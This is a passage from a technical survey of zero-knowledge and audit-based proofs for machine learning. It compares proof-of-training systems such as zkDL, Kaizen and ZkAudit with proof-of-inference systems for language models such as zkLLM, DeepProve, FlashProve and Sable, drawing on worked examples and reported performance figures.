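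The parties use truncation to make comparisons. To find the sign of a number between −256 and 255, they add 256, divide by 256 and round down, which gives 0 for a negative number and 1 otherwise. Random rounding would sometimes give the wrong sign, so the prover chooses a low mask that makes the public remainder 255 every time. For the number 5, which becomes 261, the low mask is 250, and for −3, which becomes 253, it is 2. The verifier checks that the remainder is 255. Because the remainder is the same for every number, the verifier learns nothing about the number from it.

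The substitute for the sigmoid is crude. At x = 0.5 the sigmoid is 0.62 and the substitute is 1. But unlike VeriML's polynomial, it always stays in the range from 0 to 1. Garg and colleagues rely on earlier studies for the claim that such changes do little harm to accuracy.

Step 1 handles 64 records at a time and step 4 handles 64 features at a time, so the parties need the data in two arrangements. The prover must show that both contain the same numbers, and does so by multiplying each by random vectors, much as in Freivalds' check. This check accounted for most of the measured work.

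### Records, features and memory

A party sends one number for a group of predictions, whether the sum used to compute it has 10 terms or 1,024. This is why Garg and colleagues describe the proof's size as proportional to the number of records and independent of the number of features.

That holds only for large batches. In their measurements, each batch adds about 0.59 kilobytes to the proof per record and 0.16 kilobytes per feature. The proof still grows with the number of features because the gradient and the new weights have one entry for each. Going from 128 features to 1,024 lengthens the proof by 23% when a batch has 1,024 records, but makes it two and a half times as long when a batch has 128. For the full dataset with 1,024 features, this part of the proof comes to 196 megabytes with batches of 1,024 records and 488 megabytes with batches of 128.

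The prover also doesn't need to keep the whole run in memory. It can simulate the parties one batch at a time, as in ordinary training, and load data from disk as needed. For the checks on the data and the masks, it can split the values among several smaller polynomials that fit in memory, which makes the proof slightly longer. Garg and colleagues expect that a laptop could handle tens of gigabytes of data this way. They haven't shown this, because their prototype doesn't work batch by batch and ran on a cloud machine with 512 gigabytes of memory.

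### An hour of proving for a second of training

The test dataset had 262,144 records and took up 4 gigabytes. Garg and colleagues ran everything on a single processor thread, in three phases. The offline phase prepares the masks, the data checks compare the two arrangements of the data, and the online phase proves the training.

| Phase | Making the proof | Checking it | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
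| Online | 518 s | 24 s | 196 MB |
| Data checks | 3,690 s | 2.5 s | 5.3 MB |
| Offline | not measured | not measured | under 140 MB (estimate) |
| Total | 4,208 s without the offline phase | 26.5 s without the offline phase | under 350 MB |

Plain training took about 1 second in ordinary floating point, so the proof took about 4,200 times as long. Training in the 128-bit field took about 11.5 seconds, even without truncation or an activation function, and the proof took 366 times as long as that. The first ratio is the relevant one for a company deciding whether to prove its training. The second excludes the slowdown from computing in a large field, which the protocol needs because a mask must be far larger than the number it hides. For comparison, Garg and colleagues put the overhead of zkCNN, which they call the fastest proof of inference, at about 1,500 times.

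Garg and colleagues' own ratios are both too low because they leave out the offline phase. One pass through the data needs about half a million truncations and as many comparisons, and the prover has to prove that the masks for all of them are in the right range. Garg and colleagues expect this to take the prover a lot of computation, and they didn't implement it. They point out that a company can do it in advance when its computers are idle, but the company still has to pay for the computing.

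The test also covers only one pass through the data, since 256 batches at 765 kilobytes each account for the whole 196-megabyte online proof. Ten passes would need an online proof of about 2 gigabytes. The proof is less than a tenth of the size of the dataset, but the dataset's size of 4 gigabytes is based on 16 bytes per number. Stored as ordinary 64-bit numbers, the data would take up about half as much space, and the proof would be about a sixth of the size of the data.

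A verifier who had the data could retrain this model in a second, while checking the proof takes 26.5 seconds. The proof therefore saves the verifier no computation, but it is useful because it keeps the data and the model private. Garg and colleagues have regulators in mind. US health insurers, for example, may base premiums only on a few factors such as age, location and tobacco use, but a model can often predict a person's race or gender from data like these. An auditor therefore has to examine the training process, which companies don't like to reveal.

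Logistic regression is also useful for building on larger models. Developers often take a large model that someone else has trained, use it to turn each image or text into a list of features, and train only a small classifier on those features. Garg and colleagues suggest proving the classifier's training and having the large model's owner sign the features, so that the classifier's developer can't make them up. They think the protocol could extend to neural networks whose activation functions consist of straight-line segments, but leave this to future work.

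### An auditor instead of a proof

Srivastava and colleagues report that their own method handles the same logistic regression in 7 seconds with 106 kilobytes of storage. In their method, an auditor retrains the model and compares the weights, without any cryptographic proof.

The comparison works only if both sides get exactly the same weights on different graphics processors. Srivastava and colleagues have them calculate each layer in 64-bit floating point and round the results to 32 bits, which removes most of the tiny differences between machines. Rounding fails when a value lies almost exactly halfway between two rounded values. For example, if both sides round to whole numbers and the trainer gets 2.4999 where the auditor gets 2.5001, the trainer rounds to 2 and the auditor to 3, and their models diverge from then on.

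The trainer keeps a log of which way it rounded. If it rounded a value down to 2, it records "down", and an auditor who gets 2.5001 for the same value also rounds down to 2. But if the trainer gets 3.0001 and rounds down to 3, an auditor who gets 2.9999 and follows the log would round down to 2. To prevent this, the trainer records "ignore" whenever a value is already close to a rounded one, and the auditor rounds normally.

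Each entry has three possible values, so five entries fit into a byte. Two entries for each of the 262,144 records would take 105 kilobytes, which probably explains the figure for logistic regression. Neural networks need much larger logs. The compressed log for ResNet-50, an image network with 23 million parameters, took 96 megabytes per update. The full run of 100 epochs has about 78,000 updates, so its log would take 7.5 terabytes, almost none of which the auditor needs. But the time overhead was small. An update of ResNet-50 took 24 seconds normally, 28 for the trainer and 31 for the auditor.

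If the auditor ends up with different weights, a third party needs to find out who is wrong without repeating the whole run. Both sides hash their weights at regular intervals and arrange the hashes in a tree, so that a single hash at the top depends on all of them. When the top hashes differ, the two sides compare hashes further down until they find the first interval on which they disagree. With 1,024 intervals this takes ten comparisons, and the third party then has to rerun only that interval.

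Srivastava and colleagues compare their 7 seconds with 72 seconds for Garg and colleagues' protocol, but the original paper doesn't report that figure. The protocol's online phase alone took 518 seconds, and the total with the data checks was 4,208 seconds, or about 70 minutes. In their talk, Garg and colleagues also put the prover's time at about an hour. Most likely, someone wrote seconds instead of minutes. The auditor's method would then be about 600 times faster than the proof, rather than 10 times as the comparison suggests.

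This speed requires everyone to trust the auditor, who sees the data and the weights. A trainer that builds on a secret model can use only auditors it is willing to show that model to. The tree of hashes protects an honest trainer from a false accusation, but it doesn't help if the auditor and the trainer collude, because then nobody raises a dispute. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that a client could hire several auditors, or that two competing companies could audit each other. Garg and colleagues are more sceptical, because the company under audit usually pays the auditor.

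They also object that an audit doesn't show which model the company runs afterwards, whereas a zkPoT produces a digest of the weights that later proofs of inference can refer to. But an auditor who reran the training could sign the same digest, and the company could then prove that its answers came from the model with those weights.

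## Proofs of training for neural networks, 2021 to 2024

In a regression, the gradient for a weight is the error times the input. In a neural network, training first has to find how much each hidden neuron contributed to the error by carrying the error back through the layers, a process called backpropagation.

An example network has one input, two hidden neurons and one output. The input is 2 and the first-layer weights are 3 and −1, so the neurons' sums are 6 and −2, which ReLU turns into 6 and 0. The output weights are 0.5 and 4, so the prediction is 0.5 × 6 + 4 × 0 = 3. If the true value is 2, the error is 1, and the gradients for the output weights are 1 × 6 = 6 and 1 × 0 = 0. To find the gradients for the first-layer weights, training first multiplies the error by the output weights, which gives 0.5 and 4. It then multiplies these by the derivative of ReLU, which is 1 for the first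 neuron, whose sum was positive, and 0 for the second, whose sum was negative. This leaves 0.5 and 0, and multiplying by the input gives gradients of 1 and 0.

A proof has to use the same signs in the forward and backward passes. If a prover could treat the second neuron as active in the backward pass, that neuron's first-layer weight would get a gradient of 4 × 2 = 8 instead of 0. VeriML's small neural network avoided the problem because its activation function was a polynomial, which does not switch neurons on or off by sign.

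Hydra, a system from 2021, dealt with the depth of the circuit. According to the survey by Peng and colleagues, the prover cuts the circuit by depth into smaller ones, proves each with GKR, and sends each proof to the verifier while working on the next. If four pieces each take 10 minutes to prove and 5 to check, the whole job takes 45 minutes instead of 60. The prover does the same amount of work, but the verifier can start checking before the prover finishes. Hydra also rounds the network's weights gradually, starting with the bottom layers. It freezes the rounded layers, retrains the rest to make up for the rounding, and then moves up. The survey gives no proving times for Hydra.

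### zkDL: one sign bit for both passes

In *zkDL*, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023) presented a proof of training for networks that use ReLU itself and have millions of weights. They knew of no earlier system that could handle networks of that size.

zkReLU, a method for handling ReLU, relies on the binary digits of each neuron's sum, which the prover supplies as extra private inputs. Suppose the scale is 4 and the sum, which has been multiplied by the scale twice, is 22. As a six-digit signed binary number, this is 010110, where the first digit would be 1 for a negative number. To divide by 4, the circuit drops the last two digits, which leaves 0101, or 5, and then adds the first dropped digit, 1, to get 6. The exact answer is 5.5, so adding that digit rounds to the nearest integer instead of always rounding down. The prover also supplies the digits of the gradient arriving from the layer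 above, which needs rounding too.

Write z′ for the rounded sum, g′ for the rounded gradient from above, and s for a switch that is 1 if the sum's first digit is 0, and 0 otherwise. The circuit then checks that

neuron's output = s × z′, and gradient passed back = s × g′.

Both equations contain the same s, so the prover can't switch a neuron on in one direction and off in the other. The circuit also checks that b × (b − 1) = 0 for every digit b, which only 0 and 1 satisfy. The digits therefore prove that the rounding, range and sign are all correct.

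The security theorems in the paper assume that ReLU and its gradient are the only steps that go beyond addition and multiplication, so they don't cover the square roots in Adam or the rounding of weight updates.

### Proving the layers side by side

GKR works through a network one layer at a time, because the random point for each layer comes from the sumcheck for the layer above. But the prover has to commit to the digits at every ReLU, and those digits determine the ReLU's input and output, so the prover can handle the layers in any order. The prover also commits to the weights before and after each update, so it can handle successive updates in any order too.

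Sun and colleagues use this freedom to prove many layers and updates together. If a run contains N matrix products of the same size, the prover stacks the matrices and numbers them in binary. A single sumcheck then covers a random combination of all N products, and needs log₂ N more rounds than one product would, or 13 more for 8,192 products. In effect the circuit becomes shallow and very wide, which suits a graphics processor because its thousands of small processors work at once. Stacking also shrinks the commitments, because their size grows with the square root of the amount of data. A commitment to 100 stacked matrices is 10 times as long as a commitment to one, rather than the 100 times that separate commitments would need.

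Sun and colleagues tested zkDL on an A100 graphics processor, using a network with eight hidden layers of 1,024 neurons and about 10 million weights. They used images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. The table gives averages per update for batches of 64 images.

| What the prover handles together | Making the proof | Checking it | Commitments | Rest of the proof |
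|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, one layer after another | 49 s | 46 s | 750 KB | 85 KB |
| All layers of one update | 6.2 s | 6.3 s | 270 KB | 12 KB |
| 16 updates | 0.84 s | 0.84 s | 61 KB | 0.88 KB |
| 1,024 updates | 0.86 s | 0.19 s | 8.7 KB | 0.033 KB |

The speed-up comes from keeping the graphics processor busy, since the theoretical amount of proving work doesn't fall. The time stops falling at about 16 updates, when the processor's memory is full. Batches of 16 images took almost as long as batches of 64, so most of the time probably went on the weights and their gradients, whose number doesn't depend on the batch size.

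The figures in the last row are averages per update when the prover handles 1,024 updates together. The survey by Peng and colleagues lists them under "1024 samples", which is easy to misread. Proving all 1,024 updates takes about 15 minutes and produces about 9 megabytes of commitments and proof.

At 0.86 seconds per update, a run of 10,000 updates would take 2.4 hours to prove. An A100 could probably do the training in less than a minute, so the proof would take at least a hundred times as long. The verifier would need 32 minutes and receive about 87 megabytes, and both figures would double for a run twice as long. Grouping the whole run into one proof would reduce both, but the prover would have to keep every version of the weights.

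### Kaizen: a proof that includes the last one

Kaizen (2024) generates a sumcheck-based proof for each training update and joins the updates through recursion, so the verifier's work does not grow with the length of training.

The first stage treats an update as a single layered circuit containing the forward pass, the error, the backward pass and the subtraction that produces the new weights. Xing and colleagues report that Kaizen proves the separate operations by existing methods. However, the backward pass reuses the activations to compute the gradients of the weights, so sumcheck produces two claims about the same activations, usually at different random points, and the prover has to satisfy both. At the end, only claims about the old weights, the new weights and the batch remain, and the verifier can check them against commitments.

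For the second stage, write c₀ for the commitment to the initial weights and cₜ for the commitment after update t. The proof πₜ shows that

1. a correct update turns the weights in cₜ₋₁ into the weights in cₜ, and
2. the verifier's procedure accepts πₜ₋₁ as a proof for cₜ₋₁.

After three updates, the verifier receives c₃ and π₃. If π₃ is valid, the third update was correct and a valid π₂ exists. A valid π₂ means that the second update was correct and a valid π₁ exists, and π₁ proves that the first update from c₀ was correct. The verifier doesn't need π₁ or π₂. Each proof covers one update and one check of the previous proof, so π₁₀,₀₀₀ is no longer than π₃.

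This requires the prover to prove the verifier's procedure at every update, so the procedure has to be small. The sumcheck part takes only a little arithmetic per round, but checking the polynomial commitments takes much more. In Sable, for example, the verifier makes millions of calls to a hash function. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, the Kaizen paper, therefore introduces commitments that the prover can aggregate, so that one check can replace several.

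Aggregation combines several claims into one using random weights. Suppose the prover claims that one committed polynomial has the value 7 at some point and another has the value 4 at the same point. The verifier draws a random number, such as 3, and checks only the first polynomial plus three times the second, which should equal 7 + 3 × 4 = 19. If the true values are 8 and 3, the combination is 17, and the check fails. These two errors would cancel only if the verifier drew 1. If the commitments can be added together, anyone can compute the commitment to the combined polynomial, so a single check covers both claims.

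The developer doesn't have to decide on the number of updates beforehand. Training can stop when accuracy levels off, or resume months later from the last commitment and its proof. Each intermediate version of the model comes with a proof of all the training up to that point.

Kaizen's time of 22 minutes to prove an update with 16 images comes from the first version of the paper, dated February 2024. Srivastava and colleagues point out that the network was a simplified VGG-11 with 10 million parameters, fewer than the original. The proof was 1.36 megabytes and took 103 milliseconds to check. Proving each update with generic recursion would have taken 43 times as long, or almost 16 hours, and needed at least 224 times as much extra memory.

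Later sources give somewhat shorter proving times for Kaizen. Liang and colleagues report about 15 minutes per update, and Peng and colleagues list 882 seconds, with a proof of about 1.6 megabytes and a checking time of 130 milliseconds. Their survey labels the 882 seconds "per sample", but this must be a mistake, because an update of 16 images would then take almost four hours, more than ten times as long as in the first version.

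Per update, Kaizen took about a thousand times as long as zkDL, although both networks had about 10 million weights. This is partly because Kaizen ran on ordinary processors and zkDL on a graphics processor. A convolutional network like VGG-11 also does far more multiplications per weight, because it applies each kernel at many positions in the image. And zkDL doesn't use recursion, so its verifier's work grows with the length of the run.

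### ZkAudit: real losses and later questions

Sun and colleagues trained their image classifier with the square loss, whose gradient at the output is the prediction minus the true value. Most classifiers instead use a softmax, which turns the outputs into probabilities using exponentials and a division. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024) report in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* that both zkDL and Kaizen leave out the softmax. Their own system, ZkAudit, includes it.

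Softmax is difficult to compute with fixed-point numbers because its division cancels the scale factor. In the ZkAudit paper's example, two exponentials are 1/2 and 1, so the probabilities should be 1/3 and 2/3. At scale 1,000, the exponentials become 500 and 1,000, and their sum is 1,500. Dividing each by the sum and rounding gives 0 and 1, which loses the probabilities. ZkAudit multiplies the exponentials by the scale again before dividing, which gives 333 and 667. It also subtracts the largest input from every input before taking exponentials, which keeps the exponentials small without changing the probabilities.

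ZkAudit rounds to the nearest integer with a slightly different equation from the truncation check in the first section. To divide a by c, the prover supplies a quotient b and a remainder r, and the circuit checks that

2a + c = 2cb + r, with r between 0 and 2c − 1.

For 29,568 divided by 256, the left side is 59,392, which is exactly 512 × 116, so the result is 116, where truncation gave 115. A step of −0.4 now becomes 0 instead of −1, though a step of 0.4 still becomes 0. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues found that with this rounding, a small MobileNet had the correct category among its top five guesses for 70.4% of ImageNet photographs, up from 59.1%. They tested the accuracy of existing models, which they took as a sign of how well the models would train.

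More precision helps training but slows the proof. For one update on a single photograph with a full-size MobileNet v2, the proof took 47.5 seconds at scale 4,096 and 328 seconds at scale 32,768. Each doubling of the scale roughly doubled the time because it doubles the size of the lookup tables. At the finest scale, accuracy on three image datasets was within 0.7 percentage points of ordinary floating-point training. These runs adapted a public model to a new task, which takes far fewer updates than training from scratch. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues ran the full training but only estimated the cost of proving it, which was $282 for the cheapest run within one percentage point of floating-point accuracy.

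The proof of training is the first of two stages. The developer commits to the data, and a public source of random numbers sets the order in which training uses the data. The developer then proves the training on each batch and publishes a commitment to the final weights. In the second stage, someone can ask a question about the data or the model, and the developer answers with another proof based on the same commitments. Without the first stage, the developer could answer every question using a harmless dataset it never trained on.

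A photographer, for example, could ask whether the training data contain anything similar to a particular picture. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimated that this check would cost $108 for a set of 1,020 flower photographs, or about 10 cents per photograph. Checking whether a recommendation system ranks a film lower than its model implies would cost between $0.42 and $10.59, depending on the precision. The most expensive audit measures how the recommendations would change if the training data had been different. It requires proving a second training run, which brought the total to $8,456.

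ZkAudit reveals the model's architecture. The developer also has to agree to the audit question, because a request for the entire dataset is valid.

### Proving that training protected privacy

*Confidential-DPproof* (Shamsabadi, Tan and colleagues, 2024) proves that a training procedure is differentially private. This means that adding or removing one person's record can change the probability of any resulting model only within a limit set by two numbers, ε and δ. With ε = 0.55, the probability of any outcome can change by a factor of at most e⁰·⁵⁵, or about 1.73, apart from a small allowance δ.

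Differentially private training usually limits the influence of each example on an update and then adds random noise to the gradient. Outsiders can attack the finished model to see how much it leaks, but such tests only show a minimum for the privacy loss, because a stronger attack might reveal more. They work best when the developer shares intermediate updates and some of the data with the auditor.

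A proof can cover the procedure, but neither party can be allowed to choose the noise. The developer could set it to zero every time and still follow the formula, because zero is a possible value for random noise. The verifier would know the noise and could subtract it. In one solution, the developer commits to a random number, the verifier sends another, and the developer derives the noise from their sum. The sum is random if either party picks at random, and only the developer knows it. The examples in each batch must also be chosen at random, because the privacy calculation relies on the chance that an update leaves a given person out.

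With *Confidential-DPproof*, a complete training run on CIFAR-10 took about 100 hours. The model reached 91% accuracy, with a certified ε of 0.55 and a δ of 0.00001. The times for zkDL and Kaizen do not cover a complete run.

### Small proofs, slow provers

Kaizen largely removed proof size as an obstacle to proving a long training run. Garg and colleagues' proof for a logistic regression had grown with every batch. The total size of ZkAudit's proofs also grows, because the developer publishes at least one for every batch. Each is 9 kilobytes and takes 10 milliseconds to check, so 10,000 proofs would total 90 megabytes and take 100 seconds to check. Kaizen's proof is 1.6 megabytes and takes 130 milliseconds to check, however long the run.

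Memory also became much less of a problem, because Kaizen's prover handles one update at a time. A single update can still require a lot of memory. Peng and colleagues list a server with 512 gigabytes of memory for Kaizen, although the network's weights would fit on a phone.

Proving time remained the main obstacle. At 882 seconds per update, Kaizen would need about 102 days to prove 10,000 updates. With batches of 16, that is only about three passes through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, and image networks often train for dozens of passes. Several machines could share the work on the gradient steps, but the recursive proofs must be made in order because each one needs the one before it.

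Later work has reduced the proving time. *SUMMER* (Li and Fan, 2025) applied the same combination of sumcheck and recursion to a recurrent network that processes text one character at a time, and used lookup arguments for the softmax. The network had 12 million parameters, slightly more than Kaizen's VGG-11. Proving an update took 70.1 seconds, and the proof was 165 kilobytes. At that rate, proving 10,000 updates would take about eight days.

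## Proofs of inference for large language models, 2024 to 2026

Researchers began to prove inference for language models with about 10 billion weights while others were still proving training updates for networks with about 10 million. A language model's computation is mostly matrix products, which sumcheck handles well. But each layer also has an attention step, which needs an exponential for nearly every pair of tokens. vCNN's shortcut for convolutions doesn't help with the matrix products or the exponentials.

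ZKML, a compiler that Chen, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues published in 2024, took about an hour to prove one pass through GPT-2, a 2019 language model whose smallest version has 124 million parameters. It builds circuits for Halo2, the proof system that Kang and colleagues had used for MobileNet. The number of rows in Halo2's grid must be a power of two, so a layout that needs 1.1 million rows takes up 2.1 million. Adding a few columns might reduce that to 1 million. ZKML estimates the proving time for many layouts and picks the fastest. But the prover still has to commit to every value in the grid, whereas a prover that uses sumcheck can skip committing to most of the values inside a matrix product.

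### Attention in zkLLM

zkLLM, also from 2024 and by some of the same researchers as zkDL, uses sumcheck for the matrix products and a special protocol for attention. For every token, an attention step computes three lists of numbers, called the query, the key and the value. Multiplying one token's query by another token's key gives a score for how relevant the second token is to the first. The softmax turns each token's scores into weights that add up to 1, and the token's output is the average of the values, using these weights.

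The largest model in zkLLM's tests, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMa-2, scores every pair of tokens 40 times in each of its 40 layers. With 2,048 tokens, that is about 6.7 billion scores, although the model ignores the half that relate tokens to later ones.

Suppose a token has scores of 2 and 1 for two earlier tokens. Their exponentials are 7.39 and 2.72, which add up to 10.11, so the weights should be 0.731 and 0.269. zkLLM proves this without a division:

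1. The prover uses sumcheck to show that the queries, keys and values are the correct products of the layer's input and its committed weights, and that the scores are the correct products of queries and keys.
2. For each token, the prover supplies a number to subtract from all the scores. Here it is the logarithm of 10.11, or 2.313. The scores become −0.313 and −1.313, and their exponentials are already the right weights, 0.731 and 0.269.
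3. To find the exponential of −1.313, the prover stores 1.313 as 1,313 and splits it into 1 and 313. It looks up e⁻¹ = 0.368 in one table and e⁻⁰·³¹³ = 0.731 in another, and multiplies them to get 0.269. Two tables of 1,000 entries can replace a single table of a million.
4. The circuit checks that the weights add up to 1, apart from a small rounding error. If the prover had subtracted 2 instead of 2.313, the weights would have been 1 and 0.368, and their sum of 1.368 would have failed the check.
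5. The prover uses sumcheck again to show that the output is the average of the values with these weights.

Proving a pass of 2,048 tokens through LLaMa-2 took 803 seconds on an A100 graphics processor, after a one-time commitment that took 986 seconds. The proof hides the weights and is under 200 kilobytes.

Step 4 accepts a small range of totals, so several slightly different outputs can pass. Solberg avoids this in Sable by fixing every rounding step. Like ZkAudit, Sable first subtracts the largest score from every score, so 2 and 1 become 0 and −1. A table gives their exponentials, multiplied by 1,024 and rounded, as 1,024 and 377, and a fixed rule determines how to round when dividing each by their sum, 1,401. The prover also has to show that no score exceeds the supposed maximum, but only one output is then valid.

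zkGPT (2025) cut the proving time for GPT-2 to 21.8 seconds on a 16-core processor, with more compact equations for the non-linear steps. Its paper puts zkLLM at 15.8 seconds on the same model. But as Solberg points out, it doesn't state the number of tokens, so these times can't be compared with times per token elsewhere.

### From one token to a whole reply

Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026) object in *DeepProve* that zkGPT proves only a single token and that zkLLM covers only particular components, such as the softmax. A reply may have hundreds of tokens, and the model generates each one in a separate pass. A circuit that copied this process would either grow with the square of the reply's length or have to simulate a computer's memory.

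DeepProve checks the finished reply instead. Suppose the prompt is "The capital of France" and the reply is "is Paris". The prover runs the model once on "The capital of France is". Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the model's output at "France" is the same as it was before the model wrote anything. The proof shows that the model chooses "is" after "France" and "Paris" after "is", so a single pass covers the whole reply. Sable works the same way.

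DeepProve proves about 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, a newer model from Google. Each proof takes 1 to 3.7 seconds to check. Spreading the work over several machines raises the speed to 1,855 tokens per minute. Gailly and colleagues report a 20- to 60-fold improvement over earlier systems. Most of these researchers work for Lagrange Labs, whose product documentation, Lagrange's *DeepProve*, advertises proofs up to 1,000 times faster than existing systems. The lower figure is more reliable because it comes from the peer-reviewed paper.

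GPT-2 and Gemma 3 use different kinds of attention and normalisation, so Gailly and colleagues had to support both. In *OpenLLM*, Yang, Ren and colleagues (2026) try to make it easier to support different architectures. They break a model into reusable operations, which a developer can combine for any architecture. Each operation has its own short, non-interactive proof. They report smaller proofs and less work for the verifier than in earlier systems.

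*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) uses recursion to keep the final proof short. The prover cuts each matrix into small segments, proves them separately and merges the proofs in pairs until one is left. Wang wrote circuits in this style for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters.

Such circuits replace real arithmetic with integer arithmetic, for example in normalisation. Many language models divide the values in a layer by the square root of their mean square. For the values 3, 4, 5 and 6, the mean square is 21.5, which is rounded down to 21. Wang's circuit adds 1 to prevent division by zero, giving 22. The prover supplies the square root rounded down, 4, and the circuit checks that 4² ≤ 22 < 5².

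### FlashProve

In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source prototype that its Frontier Red Team built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. The announcement, *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), gives the example of a routing service that secretly substitutes a cheaper model. It also suggests that proofs of inference could help verify that companies comply with limits on the pace of AI development. For instance, a regulator could check that a company's chips are serving approved models.

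The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400.7 billion parameters. Maverick is a mixture of experts, so some of its layers contain many small networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. Each token therefore uses 16.15 billion parameters, about 4% of the total. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that the prover's work depends on this smaller number. The commitment still has to cover all 400.7 billion parameters, because the provider can't know in advance which experts a prompt will use.

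FlashProve starts from a version of Maverick whose weights another developer had already compressed to 4 bits. It replaces all the floating-point arithmetic with exact integer arithmetic and uses tables for the non-linear functions. It works in a field whose prime is about 2⁶⁴, which leaves much more room for large sums than Sable's 2³¹.

Like Sable, FlashProve builds its commitments from hash functions and Reed–Solomon codes, which turn a small change in the data into a large change in the encoded version. To encode the numbers 1 and 2, for example, the prover evaluates the polynomial 1 + 2X at 0, 1, 2 and 3 to get 1, 3, 5 and 7. Changing the 2 to a 3 gives 1, 4, 7 and 10, so three of the four values change. The prover hashes the encoded values into a tree, and the verifier can catch a false claim by checking a few of them at random. This design needs no secret setup, and Anthropic expects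 it to withstand quantum computers, but the proofs are long because they include the checked values and their hashes.

Opening encoded weights also reveals something about them, so Solberg recommends Sable only for open models. FlashProve hides the weights by mixing in random numbers, but this works only for a limited number of openings. The shares in Garg and colleagues' protocol likewise hide a secret only until the prover opens too many of them. According to Solberg, a FlashProve commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches, or about 16.5 million requests in batches of 24. The provider then has to make a new one, which takes 39 minutes. A single H100 graphics processor would take almost five years to reach the limit, but 1,800 would reach it in a day.

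With an H100 graphics processor and 24 CPU cores, the prover handles a batch of 24 requests of 1,024 tokens each in about 223 seconds, or 110 tokens per second. The weights don't fit in the H100's 80 gigabytes of memory, so the prover loads them from ordinary memory one layer at a time, and the requests in a batch share the loading time. By Razzaq's figures, a request takes about 59 seconds on its own. A batch of 24 averages about 9 seconds per request, but each client waits almost four minutes for the proof. Larger batches bring little further gain.

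Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that only one earlier system had proved an inference of Maverick, and that it took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve is almost 900 times faster for a single request, though the two systems may have run on different machines.

Each proof is 18.78 megabytes. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that checking a proof takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads and 21 seconds on one, so extra threads hardly help. The client also downloads 6.5 megabytes once per commitment.

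The speed of 110 tokens per second refers to tokens the model reads, and a proof may confirm far fewer. Under FlashProve's default policy, as Solberg describes it, a proof confirms only the one token that the integer model ranks highest to follow the text it has read. A batch of 24 therefore confirms 24 tokens in 223 seconds. Proving a 500-token reply this way would take about 78 minutes and produce 9.4 gigabytes of proofs. An optional policy covers every token of a stored reply in one proof, but it accepts some tokens that the integer model would not have ranked first.

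FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, which chat services often use to vary their replies. It also can't distinguish a reply that the provider cut short from a complete one. The prompt and reply together can't exceed 1,024 tokens, too few for most long conversations or documents. In a passage that Constantin quotes, Anthropic calls the work "intermediate progress, and not a completed research agenda".

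Proving takes about 72 times as much processor time as running an 8-bit version of Maverick with vLLM, a widely used serving program. The ratio is 94 at the heaviest load tested. A service might accept this overhead for a small share of its answers, but the same ratio would turn a month of training into at least six years.

### Comparing the speeds

Solberg's tests of Sable used Qwen2.5, an open model with 32 billion parameters. Proving a sequence of 4,096 tokens took 92.5 seconds and would cost 6.4 cents on a rented graphics processor. The proof covers every token of the reply, the random sampling and the rule for stopping, but it doesn't hide the weights. Proving a single sequence of 16,384 tokens took 398 seconds, compared with 253 seconds for four sequences of 4,096, because the number of attention scores grows with the square of a sequence's length.

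A vendor called Attestable advertises 53 tokens per second on an H100 for the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4. *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, by noze, notes that as of 12 August nobody outside the company could rerun this test, because the company had released no software for it. The company also hadn't said which proof system it used, so nobody could assess the security.

| System | Who reports the figures | Model | Proving speed |
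|---|---|---|---|
| ZKML | peer-reviewed paper, 2024 | GPT-2 | about an hour per pass |
| zkLLM | peer-reviewed paper, 2024 | LLaMa-2, 13 billion parameters | 803 s for 2,048 tokens |
| zkGPT | peer-reviewed paper, 2025 | GPT-2 | 21.8 s, number of tokens not stated |
| DeepProve | peer-reviewed paper, 2026, mostly by the vendor's staff | GPT-2 | 174 tokens per minute |
| FlashProve | AI laboratory's own tests, 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters | 223 s for 24 requests of 1,024 tokens |
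| Sable | company preprint with public code, 2026 | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens |
| Attestable | vendor's claim, no public code | Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | 53 tokens per second |

Solberg compares models of different sizes by dividing the proving time by the number of tokens and the number of parameters each token uses. zkLLM took 30.2 picoseconds per parameter per token, FlashProve 0.56, and Sable between 0.48 and 0.75 on Qwen2.5. FlashProve was about 54 times faster than zkLLM, partly because of faster graphics processors. Attestable's figure works out at 0.6 picoseconds, so it is at least plausible.

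Solberg works for MoonMath.ai, whose system competes with FlashProve, and his measure suits Sable's dense models. On a mixture of experts with 30 billion parameters, Sable took 3.4 to 6.3 picoseconds, 6 to 11 times as long as FlashProve. The two systems' overheads are closer than they first appear, because a Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model in Solberg's own serving program, but about 90 times as long as running an 8-bit version in a faster one.

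### The model in the proof and the model that runs

Companies usually serve language models in floating point, but these systems prove an integer version. According to Solberg, FlashProve's integer model and the 16-bit model predicted different next tokens at 6.8% of positions in one set of Wikipedia texts and 9.4% in another. For Sable's version of Qwen2.5, the figure was 13.7%.

A different token isn't necessarily worse, because a sentence often has more than one good continuation. Solberg also tested integer versions of two newer Qwen models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The integer versions scored within 1.7 percentage points of the 16-bit models. He reports no such tests for FlashProve.

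The differences matter when a provider has to prove a reply that the floating-point model has already generated. If the two versions disagree at 6.8% of positions, and the disagreements are independent, they will agree on all 100 tokens of a reply less than once in a thousand times. The true rate of full agreement is probably higher, since models tend to assign higher probabilities to text they generated, but a provider still can't rely on proving such replies exactly. It can serve the integer model instead, as Solberg does, but his program takes 1.86 seconds for a request that the faster 8-bit program handles in about 1.1. Or it can accept tokens that come close enough, which is presumably the purpose of FlashProve's optional policy.

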